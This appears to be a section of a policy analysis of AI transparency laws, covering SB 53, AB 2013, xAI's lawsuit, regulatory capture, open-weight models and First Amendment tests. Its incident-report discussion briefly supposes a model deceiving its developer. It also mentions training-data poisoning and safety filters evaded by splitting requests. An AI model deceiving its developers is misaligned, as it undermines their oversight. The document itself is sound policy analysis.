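| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one |

A report could delay a release by a few days if a company finished testing at the last minute. A delay of weeks would suggest that the company had not yet written down what its tests found, which would itself be a concern.

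The American lead over China in AI seems to be short. In June 2026, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. The same summer, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Zuckerberg's essay also calls the lead short but doesn't measure it. Comparisons of released models leave out those that American developers keep for internal use, so the real lead could be longer.

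Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is 90 days. A month's delay is a third of that, so Zuckerberg's concern is reasonable if a rule actually delays releases. How much it matters depends on whether the delay holds up development as well as release. If every American model waits 30 days for review while its developer keeps working on the next one, the lead falls to 60 days but doesn't shrink further with each release.

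Repeated pauses in development do add up. If developers had to wait 60 days after finishing each model before starting the next, the second model would be 60 days late and the third 120 days late, which is more than the 90-day lead. This case is extreme because Amodei's waiting period would let developers keep working with older models. He also wants tighter controls on chips and copying to slow China down.

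Zuckerberg's point about copying also weakens his warning somewhat. If Chinese developers need three months after a model's release to imitate it, releasing it a month later delays the imitation by a month too, and the lead stays the same. A delay shrinks the lead most when rivals make progress independently. In its essay, Meta does not distinguish these cases, though it concedes that when the American lead is longer than a few months, taking more time could produce safer solutions.

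In September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back its model Muse for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026), but he still rejected an industrywide slowdown. These positions may be consistent, because American rivals can preserve the country's lead when one company waits, but not when they all have to wait. Still, Meta's decision shows that a company sometimes finds a delay of several months acceptable when it makes the choice itself.

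Some of the clearest examples of government delay came in June 2026, from the White House rather than a transparency law. Axios reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to postpone the broad release of GPT-5.6 and had forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that the United States was abandoning its strategy for winning the AI race. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, said he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

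Disclosure might reduce the need for such sudden interventions. Officials who had received regular summaries of a company's internal risks would be less likely to discover a problem only days before a release. Zuckerberg's own alternative, in which developers share partly trained models with the government, relies on the same idea. He also says the most dangerous scenario for the balance of power is one in which leading companies keep powerful models for themselves. A rule requiring companies to report on their internal models would help outsiders notice if this was happening.

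### Who gains from a regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes for its products, or fix prices. As an example of keeping out competitors, Stigler cited the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new major airline start since it was created in 1938.

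A company can benefit from a rule even without a friendly regulator. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as it raises competitors' costs by more. The company gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost does.

The $2 million rule illustrates this, again with invented figures. A large developer sells 100 million units of AI service a year at $10 each, and several small rivals sell 1 million each. Without an exemption, the rule costs the large developer 2 cents per unit and each rival $2 per unit. Some of the rivals close, and the price rises to $11. If the large developer's sales stay the same, it spends $2 million on compliance and earns an extra $100 million, which leaves it $98 million better off. If the law exempts the small rivals, they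 stay in business, the price remains $10, and the large developer loses $2 million.

Critics of the largest AI companies believe the companies want the first outcome. VandeHei and Allen reported that Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture" and said it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb." Sacks argued that the plan might suit a company with one family of models but not the many small, customized models that businesses are starting to use.

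*Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner op-ed, compares the strategy to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. Aidan Gomez's company, Cohere, is also a critic.

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar complaint about SB 53. He said the law puts startups at a disadvantage and that states should regulate harmful uses instead of dictating how people build technology, according to *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*. But SB 53 only requires disclosure and doesn't dictate how companies build models. Regulating uses could also be worse for startups, which are much more likely to build products on an existing model than to train a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often much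 more so.

Sacks, Cohere and Andreessen Horowitz have interests of their own. Cohere competes with the companies it criticizes, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and helps fund the campaign against strict rules. Their argument still has to be judged by how a rule affects small companies.

In a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code, Amodei claimed that Anthropic's proposals favor smaller competitors, and wrote in support that SB 53 and SB 1047 completely exempted companies below a certain size. SB 53's exemption is not complete, but it covers the expensive duties, which are the ones that matter for the capture argument.

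Amodei also argued that people who equate regulation with concentrated power underrate fair institutions. He compared such institutions to courts, which may seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. His argument is a good reason to want impartial regulators, but it doesn't show that any particular regulator will remain impartial. The Civil Aeronautics Board was a formal institution, yet it protected established airlines from new competitors.

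Sacks has conceded part of the reply. In October he wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's leaked bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, which he expected to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his estimate that the threshold is about a hundredth of the computation leading frontier models now use.

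Anthropic's published framework adds tests of revenue and research spending that few startups would meet, so the low computing threshold matters less than it would on its own. Sacks's warning is more convincing for midsize companies, which might earn enough to be covered while training models far behind the frontier. Legislators could reduce that risk by raising the computing threshold as the technology advances.

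The companies' behavior is also hard to reconcile with capture, at least for disclosure laws. If SB 53 protected the largest developers from competition, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed it in 2025. Instead, OpenAI sought an exemption and a trade association that represents Google and Meta opposed the bill, which suggests that the three companies saw disclosure mainly as a burden. Anthropic's support fits the capture theory better, since it already published more than most of its rivals and the bill would therefore burden it less.

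The market-power objection is stronger against a power to block releases than against a transparency rule. A blocking power controls who may enter the market, which is one of the benefits on Stigler's list, and delay can cost a company much more than paperwork. A company expecting $500 million in first-year sales from a new model would lose up to about $42 million in sales for each month of delay. A rival with several other models on sale could withstand the delay more easily. The generic-drug comparison also applies to a blocking power but not to a transparency rule, since SB 53 lets a new competitor release a model without anyone's approval.

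### Open-weight models

The charge of regulatory capture is most serious for open-weight models. In Stigler's terms, a free download is a substitute for a paid subscription, so a company that sells access to closed models would benefit from a rule that keeps open ones off the market. Such a rule could also concentrate power. Zuckerberg told Axios that centralization worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about."

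In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models help American programmers and people who defend computer systems. He persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter of support, Axios reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says companies handling security incidents, including Hugging Face, have relied on open models to fix vulnerabilities. All of these companies have commercial reasons to support open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Meta wants as many people as possible to use its technology.

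Restricting American open models might also achieve little if users can download Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. By late June, Chinese models held several of the top places in the usage ranking of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Users were switching largely to save money, and they might switch more readily if American alternatives disappeared.

The main reply is that downloadable models can be dangerous. A company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers, add safeguards and cut off attackers. Once people have downloaded a model, they can remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models for this reason. A small model, or one from a small developer, therefore isn't necessarily low-risk, which also weakens the case for exemptions based on revenue.

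Huang and Zuckerberg fear that a few companies will control AI, while Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Both fears may be justified. A model that helps thousands of hospitals find software flaws could help criminals find the same flaws, and whether it does more good than harm depends on how quickly the hospitals can fix them.

A transparency rule doesn't require lawmakers to settle this. An open-weight developer can test its model, publish the results and describe its safeguards just as a closed one can. It will discover fewer incidents because it can't monitor copies on other people's computers, but SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. Publication may be even more useful for open models because people who build on them need to know the models' dangerous abilities.

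A rule that required developers to monitor every user or switch off a dangerous model would in effect ban open-weight developers, who could do neither. They could comply with a review before release, but officials' mistakes would be harmful, whether they blocked a useful model or permitted a dangerous one that nobody could recall.

Anthropic's interest is clearer in the dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Willison reported that Amodei called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations." Zuckerberg defends the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. A ban on distillation would protect the companies whose models others copy, whether or not it improved safety. But it is not a transparency rule, so a developer can consistently oppose it while accepting disclosure.

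### Whether the industry should write its own rules

Like Sacks, Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic. But while Sacks fears that the largest companies will burden everyone else with strict rules, Karpf fears that they will write rules they find acceptable and then check their own compliance. He wants the government to take more control, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's view that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

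Karpf's main target is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. He rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, who have influence because the government sends them and can impose large fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its engineers, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. If they earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before it collapsed in 2001.

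The comparison is a good reason to distrust voluntary evaluation, but it doesn't fully apply to everything Anthropic has proposed. Its June framework includes the option of having a government agency assign evaluators at random, which would make it harder for companies to reward lenient ones. Two months after Karpf wrote, Amodei also proposed making embedded evaluators part of a law. Neither change fully solves the problem of pay, and companies would still have shaped the system from the beginning.

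AI companies can also shape which dangers a law covers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the companies' warnings shift attention to unproven threats and away from issues such as military AI, surveillance and data centers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The state transparency laws fit her concern fairly well, because they concentrate on catastrophic risks and require little disclosure about harms that already affect many people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

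Karpf's criticism applies to SB 53 in another way, because the law lets each developer write the framework that the state then enforces. This is a reason to add public minimum standards or independent checks, but not a reason for a developer to oppose disclosure. Without the law, the developer would still write its own rules, and the state could not enforce them.

### Which rules each objection reaches

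| Objection | Transparency rules | Independent audits | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak if small companies are exempt | Moderate, especially for companies just above the threshold | Strong if reviews are slow, because lost sales can far exceed the cost of paperwork |
| Delay | Very weak | Weak for annual audits, stronger if a release must wait for one | Strong when the American lead is short |
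| Market power | Weak with exemptions | Moderate while auditors are scarce | Strong, because officials control who enters the market |
| Open-weight models | Weak | Moderate if auditors expect control over copies | Strong, but so is the case for review, because nobody can recall a release |
| Industry writes its own rules | Supports public minimum standards | Supports auditors whom the company doesn't choose | Supports a public authority over an industry body |

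The ratings for transparency rules depend on how legislators write the rules. A disclosure law would deserve much of the criticism that now applies to audits and blocking powers if it had no exemption for small companies, or if it made developers wait for an official to approve each report. A developer that opposes a disclosure law on these grounds should therefore be able to point to the clause that causes the cost or delay.

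## The objections from secrecy and free speech

A disclosure that is easy to write can still do harm once it is public. A safety report may reveal trade secrets, show attackers where a safeguard is weak, or contain dangerous information, such as how to make a pathogen. Developers can also argue that a duty to publish discourages testing, and that forcing a company to speak violates the First Amendment of the US Constitution. Most of these objections are much weaker if the developer can give the same information privately to a government.

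### What publication can give away

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The table sorts four hypothetical findings by what publishing them would reveal.

| Finding | Harm from publishing it | What the public could still learn | What a regulator could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives expert-level help | Little, because the fact alone teaches nobody how to make a weapon | The finding and the type of test | The full test results |
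| The instructions the model gave | Severe | That testers obtained usable instructions | The instructions, but only for specialists with secure systems |
| The filter misses 40 percent of requests that users split into harmless-looking parts | Attackers learn which trick to use | That the filter had a serious weakness, and whether the developer has fixed it | The trick and the failure rate |
| How the developer trained the filter | Rivals can copy the method | What the filter does and how well it works | The method, if officials need it to judge the filter |

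The expert report behind SB 53 similarly advised that general details about risks can be public without undermining security, in a passage quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It said developers should handle details of specific vulnerabilities more carefully and first warn the people who can fix them. Developers can safely publish many weaknesses after fixing them.

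Google fears that outsiders could poison its training data by planting harmful material where the company will collect it. This justifies withholding a list of individual websites, but not the fact that a model was trained on public web pages. Google also worries that figures on computing power could help rivals, but this concern is mainly commercial, and Google could give those figures to a regulator in confidence.

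### Redaction and confidential filing

SB 53 addresses these worries by allowing redactions and by keeping developers' assessments of internal use confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict those assessments to staff with a specific need to know.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected after legislators made the internal-use assessments confidential. They wrote that "without ironclad safeguards" the filings could reach criminals or foreign adversaries. They said the governor's expert report warned against "this level of disclosure," but the passage they quoted was about details of concrete vulnerabilities. SB 53 requires only a summary, and only one office receives it. They also wanted the law not to require any confidential information, instead of making developers justify redactions. Under that approach, readers might never learn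 that something was missing.

Redaction also makes a report harder to check. If a company blacks out 10 pages of a 40-page report and cites cybersecurity, an outsider can't tell whether those pages contain a usable attack or an embarrassing test result. Bommasani and colleagues based their advice to California on the principle of "trust but verify," but the public can't verify a redacted report. The unredacted text that developers must keep helps only if someone outside the company reads it, as auditors will in Illinois.

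Officials could also check redactions at random. If they checked each one with a probability of one in five, a developer that had improperly hidden ten passages would have an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Occasional checks could thus discourage routine abuse.

Confidential filing also hides what officials do with the information. If a developer warns the state about a dangerous model and nobody acts, the public may not find out until someone gets hurt.

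### Whether a duty to publish discourages testing

A company can't be made to publish a result it never obtained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety test costs $1 million and saves the developer an average of $4 million by exposing problems before release, for a net gain of $3 million. Suppose also that the test has a 30 percent chance of a bad result, and that publishing one would cost $15 million in lost sales and lawsuits.

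| Rule | Expected cost of disclosure | Value of running the test |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | $0 | $3 million |
| Public disclosure | 0.3 × $15 million = $4.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| Confidential filing, at $2 million per bad result | 0.3 × $2 million = $0.6 million | $2.4 million |

Under public disclosure, the developer would save money by skipping the test. Confidential filing restores most of the incentive to run it. Legislators could also require certain tests, which SB 53 does not do, and penalize developers for skipping them.

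The best available evidence concerns what companies publish, not how much they test. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer that reveals copyrighted or personal material in its training data gives people grounds to sue, so it may rationally prefer to disclose incompletely and risk a small penalty. This too is an argument about incentives, and they did not measure how many companies behave this way. Holden Karnofsky offers more direct evidence in his account of pressure inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, but that account concerned a voluntary policy.

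The same incentive could lead companies to write less down, with engineers discussing a flaw by phone instead of email. But people who sue a company can often obtain its internal emails, so much of this incentive exists even without a transparency law.

### How California weakened its training-data law

Assembly Bill 2013, which California enacted in September 2024, requires developers to publish information about the data they use to train generative AI. An early version required "a description" of the datasets. Opponents questioned whether this was technically feasible, called key terms vague, and said the bill did too little to protect trade secrets. According to Shen and colleagues, legislators responded by requiring only "a high-level summary." They later let developers give the size of their datasets in general ranges, added exemptions, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative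 AI.

The final law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. OpenAI posted a short document that names broad categories, such as public data and information from users. In a similarly brief statement covering services from Search to YouTube, Google says its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

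They attribute such failures to three fallacies in disclosure policy:

- **The specification gap** separates what legislators want from what the required information can achieve. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on her drawings needs a way to search the dataset. AB 2013 gives her only a general statement about copyrighted material.
- **The enforcement gap** arises when nobody makes sure that disclosures are complete and true. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and the likely route, California's Unfair Competition Law, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Food labels have had similar problems. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later gave up random sampling.
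- **The impact gap** remains when even accurate information changes nothing. If every good model trained on copyrighted text, customers who object have no alternative. Companies can also adapt the label instead of the practice. After US rules made food companies disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because overreporting carried less risk of a penalty.

SB 53 does better on enforcement. Its penalties are much larger, and outsiders can rerun some safety tests on a released model, whereas they can't reconstruct its training data. The specification gap remains, since a company can still write an undemanding framework.

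A rival might improve its own model by learning which training data a competitor used, but would gain much less from a safety disclosure that the competitor's model failed a test of biological risk. The laws requiring these disclosures also serve different people. AB 2013, which covers training data, mainly helps customers, creators and people whose personal information ended up in a dataset, while SB 53, which covers safety, mainly protects bystanders.

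Disclosure about training data and disclosure about safety overlap when training data affects a safety test. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a court brief in which researchers warned that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination, meaning that a model has already seen the test questions. A regulator may therefore need some information about training data to judge whether a reassuring test result is reliable.

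### When the state can make a company speak

A law that makes a company publish something regulates the company's speech, so a court can review it under the First Amendment. In Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI describe three tests that courts use:

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
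|---|---|---|---|
| Zauderer | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The duty reasonably relates to a substantial public interest and is not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |
| Central Hudson | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Laws can survive |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other speech whose content the state dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Laws rarely survive |

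The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court refused to apply it to notices California required of crisis pregnancy centers, because the notices concerned abortion, a highly controversial subject. *NIFLA* gave companies a stronger argument that disclosures on disputed subjects deserve stricter review, though it did not create a separate test for contested opinions.

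Courts disagree about what counts as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's warning about cell phone radiation despite scientific disagreement about the danger. Courts have since struck down warnings that acrylamide and glyphosate might cause cancer, because scientists disputed the risk. Those decisions could make required disclosures about catastrophic AI risk harder to defend in court, because experts dispute that risk too.

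### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California over its training data law, AB 2013, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." The company claims that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, takes its property by exposing trade secrets, and is too vague to follow.

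District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces long extracts from the ruling. Bernal found that the required summaries of training data were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He suggested that the summaries might meet the Zauderer standard, but he applied Central Hudson because the Supreme Court has rarely used Zauderer outside cases about misleading advertising.

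xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, but Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that it could do so with more evidence. On trade secrets, he criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals," according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

The amendments that softened AB 2013 reduced the burden on developers, but they may have made the law harder to defend in one respect, because Central Hudson also requires it to advance a real public interest. Bernal wrote that further litigation might show "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries." A company could then argue that the information is too vague to justify compelling companies to disclose it.

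The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the court had not published a decision as of November 28. Bernal's ruling is therefore still the latest, and developers must comply. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company hasn't identified a single trade secret it would have to publish.

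xAI's own posted summary names only broad categories, which suggests that developers can try to comply without revealing much. But the law's list of topics is open-ended, so the state might later demand more. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

A narrow ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably affect only AB 2013, while a broad ruling on compelled speech could threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, but judges there could adopt its reasoning. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer that he expects the courts to favor California. Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight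 Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions.

### Frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports

The Ninth Circuit's most useful recent decision concerns climate disclosure. On November 9, 2026, it let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that two other duties probably violated the First Amendment: reporting indirect emissions from suppliers and customers, and reporting on climate-related financial risk (see Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). The result suggests that a state can more easily compel a company to report facts about its own operations than forecasts or facts about other people's conduct.

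The court ruled similarly in two 2024 cases. It blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, although it suggested that a state could require them to publish their existing policies. It also blocked a law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children, because the law required companies to give opinions about harmful content.

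No court has applied these decisions to SB 53, so the following classification is a prediction.

| Document | Mostly fact or judgment? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Mostly fact, such as the date and what happened | Strongest candidate for Zauderer |
| Safety framework | The company's own policy, but on subjects the state chose | Probably Central Hudson, with some risk of strict scrutiny |
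| Risk assessment | Test results are facts, but the conclusion about catastrophic risk is a judgment | Most vulnerable to strict scrutiny |

Even an incident report can require judgment. If a model deceives its developer, the developer must decide whether the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." The same requirement made the Hugging Face attack hard to classify.

California could defend its required risk assessments by pointing out that each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so the state doesn't dictate the conclusion. But Bernal treated training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose a product. That argument is weaker for a report on catastrophic risk, which mainly helps people who may never buy the model. The constitutional objection may therefore be strongest against safety disclosures, unlike the trade-secret objection,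 which is strongest against training-data disclosures.

Legislators can reduce the constitutional risk by requiring developers to disclose more facts and fewer opinions, as Sokhansanj and Arnold advise. A law could require a developer to publish which dangerous capabilities it tested for, the results, and whether they crossed the developer's own threshold. It would not need to make the developer state publicly how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

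Confidential filing helps less with the constitutional objection than with the secrecy objection. The reports in the children's safety case would have gone to the state attorney general in confidence, but the Ninth Circuit still applied the First Amendment. Still, a state could argue more convincingly that its demand was no broader than necessary if only officials saw the most sensitive material.

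### What a developer can reasonably keep from the public

A developer has good reason not to publish weapon instructions, methods for defeating a safeguard it hasn't fixed, or the location of stored model weights. It can also reasonably withhold detailed lists of training data and valuable training methods. A regulator could receive most of this under strict access rules. Weapon instructions should go only to specialists equipped to protect them, probably in the federal government, because a state emergency office can act on a warning without seeing the instructions.

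Secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold a developer's safety framework, the types of tests it ran, or a general summary of the results. Once an incident is under control, the developer can usually publish its date, its effects and the steps taken to prevent another, while leaving out the technique. The constitutional objection to requiring a plain account of what happened is also weak.

A company may believe that requiring it to publish an estimate of catastrophic risk would force it to state an opinion on a disputed subject. It could still privately give officials its test data and explain its reasoning. If it also opposes that, it needs another reason, such as evidence that the agency can't protect the information, and it should say what protection would be enough.
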